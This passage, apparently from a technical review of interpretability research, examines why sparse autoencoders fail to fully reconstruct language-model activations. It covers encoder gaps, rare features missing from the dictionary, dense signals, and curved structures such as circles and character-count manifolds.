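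The interpretability scores are weak evidence about whether the nonlinear error contains new features. The nonlinear error equals a linear function of $x$ minus the original reconstruction, so it includes the original SAE's latents with their signs reversed. A new SAE could get interpretable latents by relearning those. High automated scores are also easy to get. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

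Other researchers have trained a second SAE on the error of a first for practical reasons. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this with text from a particular domain and adds the two reconstructions together. Because the second SAE learns from the whole error, the method does not show whether the second SAE's latents come from the linear part, the nonlinear part or both.

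### Is a weak encoder to blame?

Introduced error can come from bad directions in the dictionary or from an encoder that computes the wrong strengths for them. One can separate the two by keeping the dictionary, discarding the encoder and searching for the sparse combination of directions that best reconstructs each activation. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used this approach to compare dictionaries independently of their encoders.

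Finding the best combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the usual methods are greedy. The simplest is matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the remainder, and use that inner product as its strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the permitted number of latents are active.

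Suppose the dictionary has directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(2.6, 0.8)$, which combines them with strengths 2 and 1. Matching pursuit picks the first direction with strength 2.6, leaving $(0, 0.8)$. It then picks the second with strength 0.64. It has found the right latents but never corrects the 2.6. A variant that solves again for all the chosen strengths after each pick would find 2 and 1, but it is slow on the chips used for neural networks.

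As a compromise, gradient pursuit adjusts all the chosen strengths together after each pick. It takes one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and it calculates the best length for that step. The version for SAEs also sets any negative strengths to zero. In the example, a third round would lower the first strength from 2.6 to about 2.2.

Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit to search for better combinations of latents in the layer 20 SAEs with an $L_0$ near 60, allowing each token as many active latents as the original encoder had used. Total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ hardly changed. They suggest that the search mostly fixed easy linear errors such as shrinkage. If encoder mistakes caused most of the nonlinear error, and gradient pursuit could find much better combinations, the nonlinear error should have dropped substantially.

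Gradient pursuit is greedy, so it might also miss those better combinations, but it does make different choices from the encoder. In one latent that the GDM team examined, the two methods gave similar strengths when the latent was strongly active, but their strengths were barely correlated when it was weakly active. The team also found that replacing the original encoders with gradient pursuit at the same sparsity clearly improved the output of a one-layer language model running on reconstructions.

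Searching for better codes with a frozen dictionary also can't reveal any damage the encoder did during training. The encoder and the dictionary learn together, so a weak encoder may lead to worse directions, which no later search can repair. The encoder's shortfall is called the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the sparse code that an encoder returns in one pass and the best code that a search could find. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity must have such a gap when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, even if a search could recover every feature exactly.

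The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show why. When only one feature is active, reading $x$ along each direction and setting negative values to zero gives the right strengths. When two are active with strength 1, the reading along each is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, so the encoder returns half the correct values. Doubling the readings would fix this case and break the first. No choice of weights gets every case right, although a search would. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap in a language model. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that a more expressive encoder can close the gap only if it is also trained well enough.

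O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt also trained dictionaries with different encoders. On artificial data with known true directions, training with a multilayer encoder or a full sparse search gave dictionaries about 10 percent closer to those directions than an SAE's. On GPT-2 small activations, giving an SAE with 16,896 latents an encoder with a hidden layer reduced its normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055, and its active latents per token from about 36 to about 31. That 10 percent reduction in error is larger than what Engels and colleagues got from gradient pursuit, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the SAE here was an older ReLU design on a different model, and massive activations can distort total error in GPT-2. The experiment also did not separate linear from nonlinear error, so it doesn't show whether training with a better encoder would reduce the nonlinear part.

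### How much of it does the SAE create?

Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. If they are right, a better SAE with the same number of active latents could remove much of it, but a better sparse dictionary might not help if the error comes from the activations themselves. In either case, the nonlinear error makes the language model's predictions worse.

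The way the nonlinear error changes with SAE width is some evidence that it is not mostly absent features lost through overlap. If absent features were evenly mixed with learned ones, $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ would equal $f(1 - f)$, where $f$ is the total FVU, and at layer 20 it would fall from 0.21 for the narrowest SAE to 0.17 for the widest. The measured value starts lower, at about 0.155, and stays roughly constant, so the features that wider SAEs learn seem to come mainly from the linear error. But features too rare for any of these SAEs to learn would remain in the nonlinear error at every width. And at the four layers where the nonlinear error appears to shrink with width, some of it may well be features that wider SAEs learn.

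A dense component is harder to rule out. In the three-term model, it counts as linear error only if it is perpendicular to the learned features. In the extreme case, activations are pure noise, spread evenly over all directions. If the SAE has no overall shrinkage, the best linear prediction of its error is then $f x$ by symmetry, with $x$ measured from the mean, so $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is again $f(1 - f)$. With an FVU of 0.31, 69 percent of the error would be nonlinear, although there would be no features for the SAE to get wrong. Improving the encoder or the dictionary would do little to remove this error, although one could still say that the SAE introduced it by describing noise with latents.

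Results from a different method also suggest that the SAE is not solely responsible for the error. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which breaks a model's attention layers into sparse units and predicts the layers' output from their input. On about 10,000 tokens in Pythia-160M, the length of Lorsa's error correlated with the length of an SAE's error. The paper suggests that very rare features, or nonlinear or dense components, may be difficult for both methods. However, the comparison covers only the length of the whole error, so longer activations could account for some of the correlation, and both methods are constrained to be sparse.

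The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ than Gemma Scope's SAEs, even though their total error was lower. O'Neill and colleagues call this a smaller but more purely nonlinear remainder. That description is confusing, because a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ means that the nonlinear error is a larger share of the activations' variance, not just of the error. Under the three-term model, this would mean that the medical SAEs introduced more error of their own, which is plausible because they were trained on only 49 million tokens, even at a width of a million latents. The experiment can't show whether the nonlinear error stays constant with width, because the target $L_0$ also rose with width, from 20 to about 650.

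Introduced error best explains the effect of $L_0$, because a limit on active latents forces an SAE to leave out features it has learned. It probably accounts for a substantial part of the nonlinear error, but none of these experiments measures how much. Shi and colleagues rightly treat the dense component as a proposed explanation, and caution that the part a linear map can't predict may include more than nonlinear structure.

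## Rare features missing from the dictionary

Even if Olah is right that most features are rare and still unfound, they need not make up much of the error, because each adds so little to the average. If missing features did make up most of it, the simple remedy would be to add latents or train them on text where those features are common.

### What a latent is worth

Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and its direction is perpendicular to those of all other features. Without a latent for it, the error contains the whole feature whenever it is active. A latent that captured it perfectly would lower the mean squared error by

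$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[w_i^2 \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is active}]$$

Omitting a feature with a strength of 10 that occurs on one token in 10,000 adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. Omitting a feature with a strength of 2 that occurs on one token in 100 adds 0.04. Training therefore favours the second, even though omitting the first causes 25 times as much squared error on the tokens where it occurs.

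Rare features are left out because the dictionary has a limited number of latents, and a common feature reduces the loss more than a rare one of the same strength. The sparsity penalty does not cause this preference. A JumpReLU SAE adds $\lambda$ to the loss for a latent only on the tokens where that latent is active, so the net gain is $p_i(\text{mean squared strength} - \lambda)$. This is positive however rare the feature is, as long as the feature is strong enough when it appears.

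How much this costs depends on how the frequencies are distributed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 features with a long tail of rare ones. The logarithms of the frequencies were uniformly distributed, from about one token in 16 down to one in 316,000. If such features were perpendicular and equally strong, and each latent went to the most common feature still without one, the results would be roughly as follows:

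| Latents | Rarest feature with a latent | Features missing | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1 token in 43 | 90% | 37% |
| 800 | 1 in 190 | 75% | 8% |
| 1,600 | 1 in 2,200 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2,400 | 1 in 27,000 | 25% | 0.05% |

A dictionary with 1,600 latents would lack half of the features and still explain more than 99 percent of the variance.

Rare features can make up a large share of the error only if there are very many of them. If all features are equally strong, the rare features' share of the variance is roughly their share of the features active on a typical token. Suppose an SAE captures 60 active features per token, and the missing features contribute a tenth as much variance as those 60. An average token must then have six missing features active. If each occurs on one token in a million, the model must have six million such features, and if each occurs on one in a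 billion, six billion. Olah's argument about street corners and coffee shops makes large numbers of rare features plausible, but this explanation of the error also requires nearly every token to activate several of them at once.

### Which concepts get a latent

The best-known evidence that frequency matters comes from the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues searched them for latents corresponding to individual members of categories such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. According to Engels and colleagues' summary, a concept's frequency predicted whether an SAE had learned it.

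*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports another rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues, that an SAE may need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This would be expected if a concept's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, since the billionth most common concept would then be about a billion times rarer than the most common one. By the same rule, the widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, with 12 million working latents, would reliably cover only concepts that occur more than about once in 12 million tokens.

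Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but O'Neill and colleagues note that even this SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

These checks support the frequency argument as an account of which latents an SAE learns, but they count concepts rather than measure error, so they don't show how much of the leftover variance comes from the missing boroughs. They also start from concepts that a person thought to look for, which may not be single features of the model.

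### Retraining a dictionary for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues tried to capture rare concepts without widening the dictionary. They took a general-purpose SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, and continued training it on text about one subject. For physics, they took 9,200 tokens from research papers and searched a general web corpus for similar passages, which gave them 13.9 million tokens.

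As a baseline, they continued training the same SAE on the whole web corpus. They then spliced each SAE's reconstructions into Gemma and measured its prediction error on physics text. At equal $L_0$, the specialised SAEs gave lower error than the baseline, both on research papers and on physics questions in a different format. Training on passages chosen by keyword helped much less on the questions than training on passages chosen by a neural network that compares meanings.

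To test coverage of rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent most strongly promotes, then counted how many tokens from the physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained on text found by the neural search covered clearly more of the rare tokens, including many physics terms, than the baseline. The test is indirect, since a latent can promote a word without detecting the concept behind it. But the result fits the frequency argument well, because the number of latents stayed the same and only the frequencies in the training text changed.

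They also changed the incentive itself, by replacing the average loss in training with a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t L_j}\right)$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $N$ is the number of examples in the batch. As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 11, the average is 1.1, but the tilted loss is about 6.4 at $t = 1$ and close to 11 at very large $t$. An example that the SAE reconstructs badly therefore counts heavily even if examples like it are rare.

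On a small model trained on children's stories, a 64-latent SAE trained with a very large $t$ had lower error on rare tokens than an ordinary SAE, but slightly higher error on average. Some of the error on rare tokens therefore comes from training SAEs to minimise average error. But the experiment sorted tokens by frequency, and rare tokens don't necessarily involve rare features.

The most striking gain in the paper comes from a test of editing. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers then deleted the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on a balanced set. They scored it by its accuracy on whichever of the four groups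 it did worst on:

| SAEs used for the edit | Worst-group accuracy after deletion | After deletion and retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of the width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The score was 24.4 percent without any edit, and a classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9 percent. Specialisation added 12.5 percentage points, but after retraining the advantage shrank to half a point at full width and remained large only when the researchers had first discarded seven-eighths of the latents. Gender and profession are also not rare concepts. The experiment shows that a dictionary adapted to the text being studied makes cleaner edits, but it provides little evidence of many rare features missing from the dictionary.

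### Training a second dictionary on the error

Continued training changes the whole dictionary, so it can't isolate what the original one lacked. *SAE Boost*, the method in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, comes closer because it leaves the first SAE fixed and trains a second one to predict the first one's error from the original activation. The second SAE has only 1,024 latents, about five of which are active on a token. It has no output offset, so it contributes nothing when none of its latents is active.

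The researchers tested the method at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, with an SAE they had trained on educational web pages, and at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE from Llama Scope. They trained each second SAE on a billion tokens from one domain. It reduced the unexplained variance on that domain in every case:

| Model | Text | FVU, first SAE | FVU, both SAEs | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
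| Qwen | Chemistry | 43% | 28% | 34% |
| Qwen | Russian | 55% | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen | UN debates | 31% | 23% | 26% |
| Llama | Chemistry | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama | Russian | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| Llama | UN debates | 33% | 24% | 27% |

Many of the new latents appear to represent things the first SAE lacked. One responds to hydrogen in chemical contexts, and the most similar latent in the first dictionary concerns personal relationships. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted activity better for the new latents than for a sample of the old ones, although the researchers tested the old latents on different text.

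Training latents on the error mattered less than adding latents for the domain. In one baseline, the researchers added 1,024 latents to the Qwen SAE itself and trained only those. This explained as much variance as boosting on the UN debates and slightly more on chemistry and Russian, but it used more active latents. On Russian, for example, it used 71 per token instead of 62. Retraining the whole SAE on the domain cut the unexplained variance much further, to 15–17 percent with about 50 active latents. But the retrained SAEs left roughly half of the variance on general text unexplained, compared with 28 percent before.

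Retraining sharply reduced the error without any extra active latents, so extra latents can't be the main reason for the gains. Much of the error on unfamiliar text therefore comes from how the first dictionary allocated its latents. This is good evidence that the error on such text contains features that the dictionary lacks.

Adding the second SAE changed the explained variance on general web pages by less than 1 percent, so the Qwen SAE's unexplained variance there stayed at almost exactly 28 percent. The researchers wanted this outcome because it means the new latents don't interfere. It also means that missing chemistry and Russian features account for almost none of the error on general text. In the table, boosting lowers the error on each domain to roughly the level on general text. The missing domain features therefore explain the extra error on those domains, but not the error that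 remains.

A larger error on unfamiliar text doesn't always mean that the dictionary lacks features the model has. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained SAEs on the same children's stories as the small language model they were meant to explain. Text unlike those stories activated more latents and often had a larger reconstruction error. But the language model had never seen such text either, so it may have had no features for it. Qwen and Llama had presumably learned plenty of chemistry and Russian, so features missing from the dictionary are a better explanation for the errors on those subjects.

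### Low error without the right features

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an SAE's latents represent real features, starting with the most common. Korznikov and colleagues could check this on their artificial activations because they knew all 3,200 feature directions, which they had chosen at random in a 100-dimensional space. An average of 20 features were active per token. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target $L_0$ of 20, so a perfect solution was possible. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8.

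| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs must also produce usable reconstructions from the first part of their dictionary alone. When all features were equally frequent, these two designs and JumpReLU explained about 67 percent of the variance, though BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs explained about 71 percent and recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

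The long-tailed case supports the frequency argument, but features can also be missed for reasons other than rarity. In the other case, all features were equally common and there were enough latents for each to have its own, yet three designs still missed nearly all of them.

Explained variance is a poor measure of these failures. With long-tailed frequencies, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features account for roughly 50 to 60 percent of the variance. The three weaker designs explained 71 percent, so some of that must come from latents that match no feature. A sum of 20 wrong directions can come fairly close to the activation if there are enough directions to choose from, so features can be missing from the dictionary without showing up in the error.

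TopK has the opposite problem. It recovered 43 percent of the features and left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. If the recovered features are the most common ones, they hold almost 99 percent of the variance, so the missing features can account for only about one percentage point of the unexplained 29. The rest must then be introduced error, even though every feature here is a single direction and the activations contain no noise.

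Recovery is hard in the artificial setting because twenty overlapping features at a time interfere heavily in 100 dimensions, and real models have thousands of dimensions. The simulation also leaves out correlations between real features, which would probably make recovery even harder, as Korznikov and colleagues argue. They also doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents, fully trained SAEs explained 85 percent of the variance in real activations. SAEs whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values explained 79 percent, and SAEs whose directions stayed fixed at those values explained 43 to 58 percent. Most of the variance that an SAE explains could therefore be explained without finding the model's features, although this doesn't prove that trained SAEs fail to find them.

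A larger simulation also shows that an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error without getting closer to the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than a language model has features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. SAEs with matching pursuit encoders reconstructed activations well by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

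### Measuring the absent share

Finding interpretable latents in the error proves that some of it comes from features missing from the dictionary. Estimating how much requires measuring how far adding latents reduces the error on ordinary text, then subtracting the reduction that any extra latents would produce, since wider dictionaries reduce the error even on pure noise. None of the experiments with specialised or boosted SAEs measures that baseline reduction.

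One suitable control would compare an SAE's real errors with artificial ones. A researcher would collect the errors on a representative sample of text, then generate random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. In each direction, these vectors would vary as much as the real errors do, but they would contain no sparse features. The researcher would train a new SAE on each set, with equal width and $L_0$, and test it on fresh examples of the same kind. Both SAEs would take the error vector as input, because the artificial errors have no corresponding activations. If the SAE for the real errors explained 40 percent of their variance and the other explained 25 percent of the variance in the artificial ones, the 15-point difference would measure structure that a sparse dictionary can capture and that Gaussian noise lacks. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the linear and nonlinear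 parts of the error, but without such a control.

Curved features and leftovers of the first SAE's own latents could also beat the noise, so two more checks would be necessary. The new latents would have to reappear when the researcher retrained from a different random initialization, and they would have to point in directions that the first dictionary lacks. Sorting the latents that pass both checks by how often they are active would then show how much of the error each frequency range contributes. If the contribution kept shrinking as the latents became rarer, the features still missing would probably add little. If it stayed about the same with each tenfold drop in frequency, the rarest features could account for much of the remaining error, including part of the fitted floor.

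## Dense and curved structure in the error

Wider dictionaries and more suitable training text would help much less if the error consisted of structure that a short sum of fixed directions represents badly, rather than of rare features. Such structure could be dense, using up active latents on most tokens, or curved, so that no single direction can represent it.

### Why a sparsity limit discourages dense signals

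GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 token positions, which it adds to the activation of the token at that position. These vectors lie almost entirely in a subspace of about 20 dimensions. Specifying an arbitrary point in 20 dimensions takes 20 numbers, so an SAE that represented position one direction at a time would need about 20 active latents on every token, in addition to those that describe the text.

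Training may not favour using active latents this way. Suppose position adds 1 to an activation's squared length along each of 20 perpendicular directions, and 64 sparse features of strength 2 are also active, each adding 4. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ does best by using all its active latents for the sparse features. Position then remains in the error on every token and accounts for 20/276, or about 7 percent, of the activation's squared length. Doubling the SAE's width would not help, but raising $k$ to 84 would remove the error entirely. For rare features, increasing the width helps and raising $k$ does not, because they need many latents but few active ones.

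If no other feature uses these 20 directions, a linear map can predict the resulting error. Signals like position could therefore explain the linear error that Engels and colleagues expect to remain at any SAE width.

### Dense signals that SAEs do learn

Some latents, called dense latents, are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the activations.

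Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, while others track the first letter of the next word or how uncertain the model is about its next token. Most of the latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because latents cannot have negative strengths. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

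Signals that have latents are largely in the reconstruction, so this study provides little direct evidence about the error. It does show that dense signals exist, so the error plausibly contains others that are too weak in any one direction to be worth an active latent. The retraining experiment limits how strong these can be. The new SAEs were TopK SAEs, so removing the dense subspace freed active latents for other uses. If many other dense directions had been almost as valuable as the sparse features, some should have gained latents after the removal, but few did. Any dense structure left in the error at that layer is probably weak in each direction, though it could still add up over many directions.

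### A path without a sparsity limit

One proposed remedy is to give dense signals a linear path of their own, beside the sparse dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + U V^\top x + b$$

$U$ and $V$ are matrices with $d$ rows and $r$ columns. $V^\top$ maps the activation $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $U$ maps those numbers back to a $d$-dimensional vector. The sparsity constraint doesn't apply to this path. With $r = 20$, the path could represent GPT-2's position vectors, leaving every active latent available for sparse features. The rank $r$ has to be small because with $r = d$ the path could copy $x$, and the latents would be unnecessary.

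Delisle and Tan's bypass for the dominant direction is a path of rank $r = 1$, and it reduced the content error only slightly outside Qwen-2.5-7B. The regression that Engels and colleagues used to predict the error, $Bx + c$, amounts to a path of full rank. It halves the error of the narrowest SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

Limiting the rank of $B$ and raising the limit step by step would help explain the improvement. If about 20 directions provided most of it, a low-rank dense signal would be a good explanation. If it built up slowly over thousands of directions, many missing features or dense noise would be a better explanation.

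A full-rank path is safer in a transcoder, which can't succeed by copying because its input and target are different vectors. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced skip transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward layer by

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

They added the skip term because an ordinary transcoder's output varies with its input in at most $k$ dimensions as long as the same $k$ latents stay active, while the output of the layer it imitates can vary in many more, even when the same neurons stay active.

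Paulo and colleagues compared designs on Pythia-160M, using 32,768 latents. They measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when they substituted each design's output for the real one:

| Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The skip term cut the damage by about 40 percent with 32 active latents and 60 percent with 64, and the latents' automated interpretability scores rose slightly. The size of the gain is uncertain because the ordinary transcoder unexpectedly did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

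The result shows that a dense linear path can model parts of a layer's computation that a sparse dictionary models badly. It is weaker evidence of dense features, because $W_{\text{skip}}$ can use all 768 dimensions and may simply be a good linear approximation to the layer. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of $W_{\text{skip}}$ to future work, so some of the previously unexplained error may have moved into the matrix without being explained.

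They also point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ would turn a skip transcoder into one for the residual stream. Its error could then look very small as a share of the variance, but largely because the skip path copies the activation.

### The cost of a circle

A circle takes up only two dimensions, but a sparse dictionary can still leave error on it. Suppose a feature is a point on a circle of radius 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The dictionary has $n$ latents that point at evenly spaced angles, and only one may be active at a time. The best choice is the latent closest in angle. If the point is at an angle $\varphi$ from that latent's direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is equally likely to be anywhere between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, so the mean squared error is

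$$\epsilon = \frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For $n = 8$ this is 0.050, so the SAE misses 5 percent of the feature's squared length. For $n = 64$ it is 0.0008. When $n$ is large, $\epsilon$ is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so each doubling of the number of latents removes about three-quarters of the error.

If two latents may be active at once, four are enough to remove the error. They point along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes, and any point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of them. As with position in GPT-2, the error comes from the limit on active latents. A JumpReLU SAE's loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, so it would be lower with eight latents and one active than with four latents and two active whenever the 5 percent error adds less than $\lambda$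 to the loss.

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle. The loss for these SAEs penalizes the total strength of the active latents, not their number. Wider SAEs covered the circle with latents that each responded to a shorter arc, which is called tiling. The loss fell only slightly, and it levelled off after a few dozen latents. Four latents can already reconstruct every point with strengths that add up to $4/\pi$, or 1.27, on average, so more latents can only reduce the loss by bringing that sum closer to 1.

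Tiling also affects how well a linear map can predict the error. If the SAE ignores the circle, the error is the circle itself, which is linear in $x$. If the SAE tiles the circle with $n$ latents, the best linear prediction of the reconstruction is, by symmetry, $(1 - \epsilon)x$. The best linear prediction of the error is then $\epsilon x$, which accounts for a fraction $\epsilon$ of the error's variance. With eight latents, 95 percent of that variance is therefore nonlinear. Curves that the SAE misses would thus add to the linear error, while curves that it tiles would add to the nonlinear error.

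### Curves in language models

The most detailed study of a curve in a language model concerns line breaks. To continue text wrapped at a fixed width, a model must track how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the early-layer activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 percent of their variance. Changing an activation within those six dimensions to match a different count changed the model's prediction of whether the line should end, so later layers use the information in this subspace.

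They also used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents follow the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three are active at a time. Together they reproduced the whole curve closely, with mild kinks near the latents' directions.

Two or three active latents were thus enough in a six-dimensional subspace, which weakens the argument about position in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues note that GPT-2's position vectors form a rippled helix. A dictionary could also tile that helix with many latents, only a few of them active at a time, so a 20-dimensional subspace need not require 20 active latents. However, the comparison for Claude used averages over many tokens, which cancel errors that vary from token to token, so the close match doesn't show how much error remains on a single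 token.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B using sentences in which only one quantity varied, such as the day, year, temperature or colour. The activations formed curves and surfaces. They trained SAEs of five designs and examined those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each curve, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions in the small subspace containing the curve, which a few latents would ideally span. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, repeating every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

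Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution because many partly redundant latents together represent one curve. On artificial data containing 48 known shapes, the representations were most compact with about four active latents per input. Allowing more active latents usually reduces the error, but here it spread each shape over more latents.

They criticize how hard the latents are to read, not how much the SAE misses. They accept that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the activations, and a curve that the SAE reconstructs in fragments is not part of the error. The study does not measure what share of the error comes from curves. The 85 percent threshold may also be a poor guide to ordinary tokens, because massive activations can account for most of the variance in this model.

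Dilution complicates the search for structure in the error. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different training runs can divide the same curve into different, equally valid sets of latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows a similar effect in a toy model where some features share a low-dimensional subspace. Individual latents for these features varied a lot between runs, but the subspace they spanned was much more similar than chance would predict. Requiring each new latent to reappear after retraining would therefore reject some real structure, so a fair test would also compare subspaces.

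### Circles made of ordinary features

Researchers usually find circles by plotting activations or feature directions in two or three dimensions, but a circle in such a plot does not prove that the network has a curved feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced a circle from twelve ordinary features. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of many Wikipedia passages, then trained a small autoencoder to compress these records. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Neighbouring months often occur in the same passages, and giving words that occur together similar directions helps the autoencoder reconstruct them from fewer dimensions. When the autoencoder had enough dimensions, the month directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

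An SAE could represent this circle with twelve latents, one for each month. Curvature would cause no error, because the network has no values between January and February for the dictionary to approximate.

Circles can form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues also studied one network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and another trained on the relative positions of American cities. The first network arranged its numbers in circles and the second arranged its cities as a map, even though no two numbers or cities were correlated in the training data. The networks had learned directions for continuous quantities, such as the sine and cosine of an angle or a city's coordinates. The map network's accuracy was 98 percent originally, 93 percent with only the coordinate directions kept, and 22 percent with those directions removed.

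Even these shapes come from quantities that each vary along a straight line. Four latents, one each for positive sine, negative sine, positive cosine and negative cosine, could represent such a circle exactly, although two would usually have to be active at once.

Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds of circle by checking whether the features' arrangement matches how often they occur together. The model's output may not be enough to tell them apart. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from one day of the week to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, but a changing mixture of two separate day features could have the same effect.

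### Whether curvature could produce a floor

In the circle calculation, $\epsilon$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the error has no floor. The error falls more slowly for shapes with more dimensions. If a shape varies in $D$ independent ways, apart from its strength, the width of the region each latent covers shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$ and the squared error as $n^{-2/D}$. A 64-fold increase in latents would divide the squared error by about 4,000 for a curve ($D = 1$), by 4 when $D = 6$, and by only 1.5 when $D = 20$, so the error from a shape with many dimensions could look like a floor.

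Simple curves poorly explain most of the nonlinear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. That error stayed roughly constant over a 64-fold increase in SAE width. If it came from circles tiled by latents, and the number of those latents had grown at the same rate as the width, it should have almost vanished. The SAEs may instead have learned latents along the axes, as Michaud and colleagues' SAEs apparently did on shapes of varying strength, but such latents leave little error from curvature if enough of them can be active. Days and months also appear on only a small share of tokens. Curvature could account for much of the error only if the activations contained shapes with many dimensions, or curves present on nearly every token, such as the one for character count.

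## What the error does to the model's output

The error may have little effect on the language model's output. Later layers respond to some directions in an activation much more than to others, and an error confined to directions that don't affect them would leave the output unchanged. Reconstruction scores don't measure this effect, because they weight squared error equally in every direction.

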